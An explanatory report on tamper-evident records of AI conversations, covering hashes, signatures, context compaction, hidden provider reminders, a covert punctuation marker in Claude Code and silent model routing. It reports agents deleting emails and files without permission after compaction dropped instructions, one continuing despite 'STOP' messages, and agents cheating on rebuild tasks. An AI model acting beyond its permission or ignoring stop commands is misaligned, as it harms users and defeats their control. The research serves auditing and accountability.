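# Tamper-Evident Records of AI Conversations: Verifying What an AI System Was Told and Said

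## What does a record of an AI conversation contain, and who could change it?

A record of an AI conversation is any lasting copy of what a person asked an AI system and what the system answered. It may be a screenshot, an exported file, a shared link, or a log on the servers of the company that runs the system. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, note that courts, auditors and regulators have begun to rely on such records to judge intent and assign responsibility. They also note that people can forge screenshots and silently edit exported text, and that a shared link often leads to a page the company can still change. A tamper-evident record is designed to let a reader detect later changes.

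A user might show a screenshot of a chatbot giving harmful advice when the company's log contains different words. A similar dispute arose in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She made public some of his last exchanges with a chatbot. Character.AI lets users edit a chatbot's replies, and the company answered that he had rewritten a number of them, according to CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*. In the statement CBS News quoted, the company did not specify which replies he had rewritten.

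Two months later, the parents of two young Texans sued the same company. Character.AI puts an "edited" label on replies that users have changed, according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024), and the parents' lawyers said that nobody had edited the logs they cited. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle several such suits, according to an editor's note on CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025), but a settlement doesn't require anyone to establish who typed which line.

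### From the question to the answer

Following one request shows where two copies of a conversation can diverge. By default, a language model does not carry anything over from one request to the next, so the software around it must resend the whole conversation each time. Developers reach Anthropic's Claude models through an API, an interface for other programs, and must send the full history with every new message unless they use a newer option, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*. OpenAI describes its text requests the same way, though it also offers to keep the conversation on its servers.

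Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and that developers can write them. The model then continues a conversation containing replies it never gave, and even an accurate log of the request will contain those invented replies under the assistant's label.

The provider or developer places a system prompt before the conversation history. It contains instructions that, for example, set the assistant's role and limits. The software may also add notes from earlier sessions, the contents of files, and the results of tool calls. In a tool call, the model outputs a request for the surrounding software to do something, such as run a search, and the software adds the result to the model's input as text.

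All of this has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. The model's reply also counts toward that limit, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives the window for Claude Fable 5.2 on paid plans as a million tokens and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software may compact it, replacing older turns with a summary.

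Anthropic's *Explore the context window* shows the rough proportions with an example. A user of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, types a 45-token request to fix a login bug. The figures are illustrative, and the table groups some of the smaller items.

| What enters the context window | Tokens | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 4,200 | Nothing |
| Notes from earlier sessions, details of the computer, lists of tools and skills | 1,530 | Nothing |
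| Standing instructions from the user and the project | 2,120 | Nothing |
| The typed request | 45 | Full text |
| Four files that the model reads | 6,900 | One line each |
| Two sets of rules that load along with those files | 670 | One line each |
| Search results | 600 | One line |
| Output of the software tests | 1,200 | A brief notice and the pass count |
| Reports from an automatic formatting tool | 220 | Nothing |
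| The model's explanation, edits and closing summary | 2,200 | Full text |

The user sees about 2,250 of the roughly 19,700 tokens in full, or 11%. An ordinary chat without files or tools has fewer layers, but it still includes the system prompt and earlier turns.

The example leaves out the model's hidden reasoning. Current models usually work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers who use Claude never get that text. At most they get a summary written by a different model, and on recent models the field is empty by default. The full reasoning is sent only in encrypted form, and the developer's software passes it back unread with the next request. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening Claude Code's session logs on disk to read the reasoning and finding 600 characters of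 encrypted data instead.

### Three records of one exchange

One exchange can therefore leave three different records, and two people arguing about "the log" may not have the same one in mind.

The displayed transcript is the messages a user sees in the interface, in an export or through a shared link. The user holds any screenshots or exported files. The company keeps the content that a shared link opens.

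The stored record is the copy of the conversation and its metadata (times, model name, account) that a company keeps. That company may be the provider, which runs the model, or a business that deploys the model in its own product, such as a shop with a help chatbot. The two may well keep different things. A stored conversation at OpenAI can include messages, tool calls and tool outputs. OpenAI keeps individual API responses for 30 days by default, or longer if they belong to a stored conversation, and a developer can switch the storage off.

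The model input is everything the model received before it produced one reply, including text the user never saw. It explains the reply best of the three and is the hardest to obtain. Software assembles it anew for each reply, and a full copy survives only if somebody chose to save one. The deploying business can save the request it sent, but that copy lacks anything the provider added afterwards. The provider can save what reached the model, but not what appeared on the user's screen. There may also be other software between the two. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for attaching signed receipts to model answers, describes how such layers often add default settings, rewrite prompts, insert policy instructions and redact outputs.

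When a user edits a reply on Character.AI, the displayed transcript shows the user's wording and the label. The stored record presumably contains some sign of the change, since the company was able to find it. The service likely also sends the edited wording back to the model as history, though the company's statement did not address this. If so, the model's next reply builds on a line it never wrote.

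### Five questions about a record

Someone who sets out to verify a record may want to know any of five things:

1. Is the text unaltered since someone first recorded it?
2. Is anything missing, such as earlier turns, an attached file or a deleted message?
3. Who produced it? A line under the assistant's name may come from the model, from a developer, or from a user with an edit button.
4. When did the exchange take place?
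5. Which model was behind the answer, and which instructions had it received?

Showing that a record is unaltered does not show that it is complete. The family of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death and quoted from his conversations with ChatGPT. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint included "selective portions of his chats" that needed more context, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. It did not accuse the family of changing the text. "Selective" is the defendant's description, and any complaint has to select. But if OpenAI is right, the excerpts were unaltered and incomplete, and verifying every quoted sentence would not have answered its objection.

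### Who could falsify a record, and why

Users can falsify a record most easily. They can fake a screenshot, edit an export or leave out the message that provoked a bad answer, and they may do so for money, for attention or to embarrass a company. In June 2024 a post on X appeared to be an error message that a Russian propaganda account had published by mistake after its credits for OpenAI's GPT-4o ran out. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) concludes that the message could not have come from the company's models and that someone had apparently made it by hand. The message contained invalid code and the wrong name for the model. Posts about the supposed exposure spread at least a thousand times further than the original.

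Anyone could check those two flaws. For the rest, the public had to rely on what OpenAI said, and OpenAI held the account's usage records and had an interest in the answer. Whoever ran the X account really had used OpenAI's models for earlier posts, so proof that the person was a customer would have wrongly suggested that the models also wrote the disputed post.

Providers alone control how they store and present the history, and a provider facing a lawsuit has a reason to want a milder one. The threat model of Xing and colleagues includes a provider that changes or deletes questions, answers and metadata, shows incompatible histories to two devices on the same account, or drops and reorders messages while generating an export. These are possibilities that a design should withstand, not findings about any company. The threat model also covers a user who confirms a conversation and later denies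 it.

A business that deploys an AI system has its own logs and often writes the system prompt. After a complaint, it could tighten the prompt and claim that the new version was in use during the conversation.

There is some evidence of misbehaviour by resellers, which sit between the customer and the provider. Guan cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to be compatible with the official interfaces to well-known models. They found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers. Performance diverged by up to 47.21%, and 45.83% of the endpoints tested failed a check of the model's identity. The obvious motive is to charge for an expensive model while running a cheap one. A researcher who bought access this way could have kept careful logs and still recorded the wrong model's name in every entry.

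People acting without the company's knowledge could also change the record. An employee with database access might want to hide a mistake, and an intruder with stolen credentials might want to hide the break-in. Either can do much of what the company could do to the stored record, so an honest company can present a false log without knowing it.

### Hashes, signatures and "tamper-evident"

Most technical defences start from two tools. One is a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256, the hash function in Guan's design, turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Security depends on the assumption that nobody can, in practice, find two texts with the same hash. Someone who wrote down the hash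 of a transcript in March can check in June whether the file before the court is the same, without having kept a copy.

The hash protects only what goes into it. In the design of Xing and colleagues, one entry holds a question and its answer, and its hash is

node hash = Hash(parent hash ‖ question ‖ answer ‖ model settings ‖ file information ‖ timestamp)

where ‖ means "joined to". The parent hash is the hash of the entry before, which links the entries into what cryptographers call a hash chain. Altering one character of the answer, or the time, changes the result. The list has no separate field for a system prompt or for hidden reasoning, though, so even this purpose-built record is closer to the displayed transcript than to the model input.

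A hash alone is not enough, because anyone who can rewrite the record can also compute a new hash and replace the old one. The hash must either be stored where that person can't change it or be signed. A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the text and that it is unchanged. Without the secret key, a forger should be unable to produce a signature that passes this check. The checker still has to know that the public key belongs to the supposed signer, and an intruder who steals the secret key can sign anything.

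A valid signature shows who vouches for a text but doesn't show that the text is true. Guan writes that if the signer is malicious, checking the signature proves only that this signer signed. Even with an honest signer, Guan's receipts would not rule out a hidden prompt or establish which version of a model was used.

The word "signature" is also used more loosely. Anthropic returns Claude's encrypted reasoning in a field named "signature", which AWS's *Thinking encryption* says is used to verify that Claude generated a block of reasoning when a developer sends it back. Since 2026, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API has also checked that the system prompt, tools and messages before such a block are the same ones that produced it. If they differ, the API returns an error, unless the developer has agreed to have the reasoning dropped. The rule covers all API accounts on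 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it covers only accounts created on or after August 31, 2026.

This is a working tamper check on live conversations, but Anthropic built it to stop rivals from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. Anthropic holds the key, as McCanna points out, and the user's machine never receives it. A judge with a printed transcript cannot run the check.

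A tamper-evident record can be altered, but not without leaving a sign, like a broken seal on a medicine bottle. A tamper-proof record could not be altered at all, and none of these tools provides that. Xing and colleagues trace the idea of tamper evidence to an audit-log scheme by Schneier and Kelsey, who aimed to make tampering detectable at a later audit rather than to prevent every attack. Somebody therefore has to carry out the audit, and a failed check shows that the text has changed but doesn't restore the original. Character.AI's "edited" label is a more limited way to show that text has changed. It warns a reader only if the company applies it reliably and nobody has cropped it out of the screenshot.

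## What happens to the record when a long conversation is compacted?

The records of a long conversation can diverge without anyone tampering with them. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the software usually compacts it into a summary. From then on, the model works from that summary, while the user may still see every message.

An agent that reads files and runs tests for hours can fill even a million-token context window. Long conversations also cost more with every turn, because the software resends the whole history each time. In *Automatic context compaction*, a worked example from Anthropic, Navid (2025) has Claude process five customer support tickets. Without compaction, the requests grew from 1,732 tokens for the first to 10,642 for the seventeenth, and they totaled 109,269 tokens for 4,238 tokens of output. With compaction, the total by the fifteenth turn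 was 53,772 tokens, compared with 88,047 without it. The quality of the answers also degrades as a conversation grows, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

### Trigger, summary, replacement, continuation

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a version of compaction that runs in the developer's own software. After each reply, the software counts the tokens. When the count passes a threshold, 100,000 by default, the software adds a message asking Claude to summarize the task and any constraints the user set, the work done so far, discoveries, next steps and the user's preferences. The software then replaces the entire message history with the summary, and Claude continues from there. In Anthropic's illustration, a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to 2,000 or 3,000.

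The request for a summary is labeled as a user message, although no user typed it. In the illustration, the new history is then a single message labeled as the assistant's, so the user's original request remains only in Claude's paraphrase. A log of the model input at that moment would contain nothing the user wrote.

Long tasks repeat these steps, and each summary builds on the one before. Navid prints both summaries from the support-ticket run. The first includes the tracking number that one customer had reported as invalid, and the names of the product another customer had ordered and the one that arrived. The second omits the number and describes the mix-up only as "wrong item received". This hardly mattered because the agent had already finished both tickets, but answering a later question about those details would have required going back to the original conversation. Anthropic lists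 tasks that need precise recall of early details as less suitable for compaction.

### What the main designs keep

Developers who use OpenAI's models can have the server compact a conversation at a set token count, ask for compaction at any point, or send the history to a separate endpoint (an address for one kind of request) that returns a shortened version. The result includes an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". OpenAI's *Compact conversation* states that the separate endpoint returns all the user's messages, followed by a single encrypted item. According to earlier documentation quoted in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, user messages stay word for word, while the assistant's messages, tool calls, tool results and encrypted reasoning go into the item. OpenAI's coding agent,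 Codex, calls this endpoint automatically once a conversation passes a limit, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

Under this design, an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" should still reach the model in the user's own words, but the assistant's side of the conversation becomes unreadable. If the assistant proposed deleting a folder and the user answered "yes, go ahead", the compacted history contains the user's answer in plain text, while the proposal remains only inside the encrypted item, if at all. In a single informal test, one developer in the forum thread asked about information that was now only in the encrypted item and got an accurate answer. The same developer noticed that the logs in OpenAI's dashboard did not show the compaction.

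With Anthropic's server-side compaction, Claude writes the summary and the developer receives it as ordinary text. The developer can keep the latest turns word for word and rewrite the instructions for the summary. Anthropic suggests rewriting the instructions when "the default summary drops something a later turn needs".

Context editing, also from Anthropic, removes material by rule instead of summarizing it. When a request passes a threshold, again 100,000 tokens by default, the API clears the oldest tool results, such as file contents and search results. It keeps the latest three and replaces each of the others with a placeholder. This happens on Anthropic's servers after the developer's software has sent the full history, so a developer who logs every request has a record of more than the model received. The response includes the amount cleared, for instance eight tool uses and 50,000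 tokens. Because the API clears the oldest results first, a careful reader with the request, the settings and the response could probably work out which results it cleared. Anthropic's check that earlier turns are unchanged still passes after these removals, so passing it doesn't show that the model received everything.

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. When it compacts a conversation, it saves the summary as an entry in the transcript, with a pointer to the first message it kept in full, according to *Compaction behavior and settings*. The older messages stay on disk, and compaction changes only what the model sees on the next turn. If the history is very long, the summarizing model receives only the newest messages, older user messages and a sample of the rest, with a note of the size of each gap. By default, the software then checks the summary's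 structure and whether it has kept pending requests and exact identifiers. The documentation does not list standing instructions among those checks.

Ordinary chat products do much the same. On paid plans with code execution enabled, the Claude app automatically summarizes earlier messages and preserves the full chat history for Claude to refer to. Anthropic tells users that they may notice Claude "organizing its thoughts" in a long conversation. AWS's *Chat history compaction in Amazon Q Developer*, about Amazon's programming assistant, states explicitly that the complete conversation stays visible until the session ends, while the model answers from the summary.

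| Design | Who decides when | Who is notified | Can people read the summary? | Where the original survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | The developer, by request or by setting a threshold | The developer, through the encrypted item in the response | No | In the developer's copy, or at OpenAI if storage is on |
| Anthropic's API, compaction | The developer, by request or by setting a threshold | The developer, through the summary in the response | Yes | In the developer's copy, if there is one |
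| Anthropic's API, context editing | The developer sets the rule and the API applies it | The developer, through counts in the response | There is none | In the developer's copy, if there is one |
| OpenClaw | The software near the limit, or the user with a command | Nobody by default, unless the summary fails its checks | Yes | On the user's disk |
| Amazon Q Developer | The user, after a prompt at about 80% of capacity | The user | Yes | On screen until the session ends |

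Someone using a product built on either company's API depends on the developer to pass the notice on.

### An instruction that only the user can still see

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to tidy a shared drive and adds "ask before deleting anything". For two hours the agent lists duplicates and waits for approval before deleting them. Then the conversation reaches the threshold for compaction. The summary that replaces it covers the task, the finished folders and the plan to clear old duplicates from the rest, but leaves out the instruction to ask. The manager types "carry on", and the agent deletes forty files without asking, including the only signed copy of a contract.

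When the model made the deletion, its input contained the summary, "carry on", and perhaps a few recent turns, but it no longer contained the original instruction message. The manager's screen shows both that message and the deletion, so the model appears to have simply disobeyed. Every line on the screen is genuine, but even if each had carried a valid signature, the manager could not have learned from the signatures that the message was missing from the model's input.

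If nobody kept the summary, the company behind the agent can also wrongly blame compaction for losing an instruction that the model had but didn't follow, and the manager has no way to check.

In a similar case in February 2026, an OpenClaw agent reportedly started deleting emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta. Yue had told it to suggest which emails it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Yue wrote on X that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The same workflow had run for weeks in a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). The test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, in which case the testing could not have exposed the fault.

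All of this comes from Yue's own account, and the reports differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails, and attributes even that to Yue. In Yue's screenshot, one command targets every email older than February 15 that isn't on a list to keep.

The cause isn't settled either. Someone on X suggested that instructions to "be proactive" were to blame. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's reply that she had deleted all she could find beforehand but might have missed something. Losing an early instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", since those messages were new. The summary would show whether the original instruction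 was lost, but the posts quoted in these reports don't include the summary.

### How often instructions disappear

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on Yue's case. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, an inbox of 460 emails and instructed it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The inbox came to about 157,000 tokens, and the software compacted the conversation when it reached 100,000. The researchers then continued each of 20 compacted sessions five times with messages such as "Keep going," none of which authorized a deletion.

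No session contained a deletion before compaction, but 30 of the 100 continuations did afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in 25 of the 100. Deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 continuations without the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of continuations with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction does not fully explain the deletions. In one of the 13, the agent asked for confirmation while already calling the delete tool. The percentages are rough because all 100 continuations branch from the same 20 histories.

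*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks that each tempted the model to break a rule, such as one against emailing anyone outside the company. When the rule was in context, no model broke it. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs overall, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. To check that the missing rule was the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without it, and the model broke the rule in 60% of runs. When Chen added the rule back to the same summary, there were no violations.

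Chen also had models continue from summaries that other models had written. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. A log that identifies only the model that took the action can therefore leave out a large part of the explanation for a violation.

The rule's location also mattered. In a smaller test with three models, the software preserved the system message, and rules there remained fully effective, while violations of rules in a user's message rose by 50 percentage points. Chen's summaries were deliberately short, which probably makes the overall figures worse than they would be in many products. When Chen varied the length, 23% of the rules survived in 15-word summaries and 88% in 300-word summaries.

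Estimates of how many instructions survive compaction differ widely. Wang and colleagues planted instructions in long histories, mostly of about 100,000 tokens, and found that an average of 17% made it into the compacted version. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied 44 real coding sessions, in which 81% of the 269 constraints users had set made it into the next summary.

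Much of the gap probably comes from the set-up. Wang and colleagues mainly tested smaller open-weight models (which anyone can download), and in the standard test they stated each instruction only once, at the start. Many instructions were unrelated to the surrounding conversation, such as writing every number as a word. A programmer's constraints usually concern the program, so a summary of the work is more likely to include them. The higher figure is therefore likely more accurate for coding agents.

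However, that 81% is an average across very different kinds of instruction. Summaries lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The last two categories include instructions like "Ask before deleting anything."

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. Salle and colleagues also had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a rule had dropped out, nothing in the set-up restored it. The models differed a lot, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. The missing rules can't explain why agents began to cheat in this experiment, because the cheating started before the first compaction. None of the three studies tested the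 leading models of late 2026, which may well write better summaries.

### The case for compacting

Salle and colleagues also provide good evidence in favor of compaction. They varied the point at which compaction starts from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long research and programming tasks barely changed. Early compaction did hurt GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, whose score for replicating research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38. But agents of this kind keep most of their work in files that they can reread after a compaction. They can't recover an instruction that existed only in the conversation.

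The alternatives also have drawbacks. Software could stop at the limit, which ends the task, or drop the oldest messages outright. When Wang and colleagues kept only the five most recent turns, almost none of the instructions planted at the start survived. A larger window postpones the problem but makes each request more expensive.

Much of the loss is also avoidable. Wang and colleagues had a small second model read each user message, keep a separate list of standing instructions and attach that list to the summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived. This added at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of conversation, a delay worth accepting when an agent has permission to delete things.

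An even simpler approach, saving the full history in a file and telling the model where to find it, improved no model's score in the tests by Salle and colleagues, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Those scores measure the finished work, not obedience to instructions, but they give little reason to assume that a model will look up what its summary left out. The file would still be valuable to anyone who later had to find out what happened.

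### What a record would need

To settle the office manager's dispute, someone would need the full original conversation, the exact summary the model received, and the moment the summary replaced the older turns. The record would also have to link the summary to the messages it replaced. Otherwise, a reader couldn't tell whether the software had dropped the instruction while summarizing or kept it word for word among the recent turns.

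Chen's results are a reason to also record which model wrote the summary. If that model read only a sample of the history, as can happen in OpenClaw, the record should include the sample. After ten compactions, the record should include all ten summaries, because an instruction missing from the last may have been missing since the second. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since a million tokens of English text take only a few megabytes.

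OpenClaw comes closest to this among the designs in the table. Its transcript contains the summary, the pointer and the older messages, but the owner can edit them on disk. Anthropic's API returns a readable summary, but the developer has to save it along with the turns it replaced. With OpenAI's API, a developer can save the encrypted item and its hash, and later show that nobody has swapped it for another. But a court still couldn't tell whether the item mentioned a particular promise or warning from the assistant unless OpenAI, which can presumably decrypt it, cooperated.

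In a chat service described in Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction*, the interface grays out the messages that have been summarized and marks the boundary with a divider, which the user can click to read the summary. The office manager could have noticed that the instruction was missing by reading the summary there. Users can also edit the summary, so the manager could have put the instruction back before typing "carry on". A record of that service would have to keep a timestamped copy of every version of the summary. Otherwise, the manager could add the instruction after the deletion and make it look as though the model had received it all along.

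## What else do providers add, swap or withhold without showing it?

Compaction changes the model's input when a conversation outgrows the context window. Providers also change what a model receives, or what a user sees of its output, for safety or commercial reasons or by mistake. The displayed transcript often shows no sign of these changes.

### Reminders appended to a user's message

Anthropic sometimes adds a note to the end of the user's message before Claude receives it. The system prompts that Anthropic published for two models in autumn 2025 include the reason: "Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations." The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, lists six such notes, including "cyber_warning", "ethics_reminder" and "long_conversation_reminder". Anthropic may send one when the user's message triggers a classifier (a program that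 sorts messages into categories, such as harmless and risky) or some other condition applies.

Anyone who read the published prompt could therefore learn that the reminders exist, but the passage doesn't give their wording or exact triggers. The chat window shows the user's message as typed, so if Claude becomes more cautious at the fortieth message, the user can't tell whether it received a reminder or just reacted to the conversation.

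The reminders also make it harder to tell who wrote what. Users can type text inside similar tags and pretend that it comes from Anthropic. In the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic warns Claude about this and adds that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions. That may help Claude decide what to follow, but it doesn't help someone reading a log of the model input later to work out who wrote a tagged paragraph below the user's question. The log would have to record the author of each passage within a message, because text labeled "user" can come from either the user or Anthropic.

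Developers who use an API may not see the full prompt either. In August 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found that OpenAI's API gave GPT-5 the current date in a hidden prompt, even when the developer had supplied a system prompt. If the model miscalculated a deadline, the developer's log of the request would not include the date the model had used.

### A signal in the punctuation

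In June 2026 a developer examined the copy of Claude Code on their own computer and found that it could hide information in a sentence about the date. Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, prints the relevant code. The software normally inserted "Today's date is 2026-06-30." into the system prompt. If the user had set it to send requests to an address other than Anthropic's own, it compared that address with a list of domains, many of them belonging to Chinese companies or to resellers. It also looked for the names of Chinese AI labs in the address. The apostrophe in "Today's" then depended on the result:

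| What the software found in the address | Apostrophe | Unicode number |
|---|---|---|
| No match | ' | U+0027 |
| A listed domain | ’ | U+2019 |
| The name of an AI lab | ʼ | U+02BC |
| Both | ʹ | U+02B9 |

If the computer's time zone was also set to Shanghai or Urumqi, the date was written as 2026/06/30. The four possible apostrophes and two date formats make eight versions of the sentence, enough to encode the answers to three yes-or-no questions about the user.

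Malwarebytes, a security company, points out that the text still looked ordinary to users and to most developers reading logs. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that the release notes for the version that introduced the check did not mention it, and credits a Reddit user with discovering it. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, called the check an experiment from March against unauthorized resellers and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). He said the team had since built stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the check. Anthropic was removing it by July 1, according to Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026).

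News reports described a tracker for users in China. But under the code that Thereallo printed, someone in Shanghai who connected directly to Anthropic would have received the ordinary sentence. The code also checked the address of anyone, in China or not, who used an internal company gateway or a research set-up. The secrecy itself did damage, as Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code at work and cited "back-door risks" in its memo, according to Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*. Thereallo did not consider the feature malicious, but argued that Anthropic could have sent the same information openly, in a documented field.

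A developer could have discovered by comparing hashes that two identical-looking versions of the sentence differed, but not what the difference meant. Hash checks can also cause false alarms. Word processors routinely turn straight apostrophes into curly ones, and the curly apostrophe was the mark for a listed domain. A log pasted through a word processor would have failed a hash check, and it could also have made an innocent user appear to have gone through a reseller. A record of model input therefore has to preserve the exact characters, not just the wording.

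Anthropic also puts an imperceptible watermark in text that Claude writes. *Provenance, Not Proof*, from the United Nations University, explains that in this case Anthropic announced the practice, to comply with the EU's AI Act. Readers can therefore know that the watermark may be there.

### A different model for a single message

In September 2025 some ChatGPT users complained about GPT-4o's replies. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, which OpenAI had designed to handle such topics with extra care. Turley said the switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

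Users received no notice of a switch, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had earlier described routing as a safeguard for "acute distress", but a review by a user named Lex found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model too. Critics objected mainly to not knowing when the safeguard applied. If someone saved such a chat with "GPT-4o" at the top, the record would name the wrong model for some of the replies.

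Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but its answer is weak evidence of which model wrote an earlier reply. The system chooses a model for each message, so the answer describes at best the model that handled the question. Lex also found that questions about the model's persona triggered a switch, so asking could itself have changed which model replied. The reliable solution is for the service to save the model's name with each reply when generating it.

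Anthropic later notified users of a similar switch. Its classifiers moved about 5% of Claude Fable 5 sessions to Claude Opus 4.8, and a notification showed which model had answered, according to Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team conceded that the classifiers were "trigger-happy". A notification lets the user object or rephrase the question immediately. It helps later readers only if the export or log includes it, and it is still the provider's own statement, which outsiders can test only indirectly.

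Switching models can also change the input. The conversation includes Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and some models can't read other models' reasoning. If a developer moves a conversation from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, the API drops the earlier reasoning without returning an error, according to Anthropic. The developer's log still contains the encrypted blocks, which the second model never received. Anthropic doesn't charge for the blocks it drops, and a lower token count may be the only visible clue.

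### Reasoning that comes back as a paraphrase

Developers can get a summary in place of Claude's raw reasoning. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. A lawyer who quotes the "thinking" section of a developer's log as evidence of why the model acted may therefore be quoting another model's paraphrase.

Anthropic treats some messages to the user the same way. Several recent Claude models can write notes between tool calls to update the user on what they have found and what they will do next. By default, the developer receives an empty field instead of each note, and can get at most a summary, normally a sentence or two, while the model keeps working from the full note.

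This could matter in a case like the office manager's from the previous section. Suppose the agent wrote that it was about to delete duplicates "including those in the contracts folder", and the summary read "Removing duplicate files". The manager would never have seen the agent's warning, yet the records of what the agent wrote and what the manager saw could both be accurate.

Anthropic says it returns only summaries of the reasoning to prevent misuse, and its API may refuse requests that try to get the reasoning into the answer itself. A developer can at least measure how much is missing, because Anthropic charges for all the reasoning tokens, not for the summary. If the bill shows 3,000 output tokens and the answer has 200, the model wrote far more than anyone outside Anthropic can read.

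The encrypted copy has some value because Anthropic could presumably decrypt it for a court, but an independent expert couldn't do much with it alone. Blocks from four of the newest models work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one, so the expert couldn't continue those conversations from a separate account to see how the model behaves.

### Answers that disappear or change

Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that checks the growing text may not react until the user has read several sentences, which the service then replaces with a stock refusal. In February 2023 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The transcript includes a bracketed note that the chatbot had written a list of destructive acts and that the message had then vanished. In January 2025, users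 of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek reported that answers on subjects politically sensitive in China disappeared in front of them.

The filter is presumably meant to keep text that breaks the provider's rules off the screen, and checking everything first would delay each answer. But it leaves two genuine versions of the same reply. A screenshot taken ten seconds in would contradict an export made the next day, and an investigator who didn't know about the filter would probably suspect the screenshot. Readers of Roose's transcript had only his account of the deleted list. To settle such a dispute, the provider would have to keep the deleted text and the time it was replaced.

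A stored record can also change later, apparently by accident. In May 2026 a developer described such a case on OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread titled *`responses` corrupts previous conversations `assistant` item*. The developer's chatbot sent users some fixed messages that no model had written. The developer saved one in a conversation on OpenAI's servers, under the assistant's label, and could retrieve it normally. After the next request for a model reply, the message was no longer in the conversation's list of messages. When the developer requested it by its ID, the server returned an item with the same ID and the status "completed", but the author was now "unknown" and the text was "<unknown message>".

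Another user tried a simpler version with an older model and could not reproduce the problem. The developer replied with a full script, and someone suggested that adding a second system message mid-conversation might not be supported. Nobody in the thread found the cause or a fix, so this may be a bug, an unsupported use, or some of both.

In either case, the stored record had lost a message that a customer may have read and acted on. The changed item didn't show what it used to contain or when it had changed. The server's response included the size of the model input, 45 tokens, but not the text, so the developer couldn't tell whether the model had received the message before it disappeared. The developer could show the change only by keeping an earlier copy, and anyone else would have to trust that copy. A signature from OpenAI on the original item would have let others verify it.

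### What published system prompts show

Providers can reduce some of this uncertainty by publishing their system prompts. Anthropic began doing so in August 2024 with the prompts for three models (Willison, 2024, *Anthropic Release Notes*). It now has a page for each model, with dated entries where the prompt has changed. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, has one prompt from October 2025 and another from January 2026, so a model's name alone doesn't identify its instructions.

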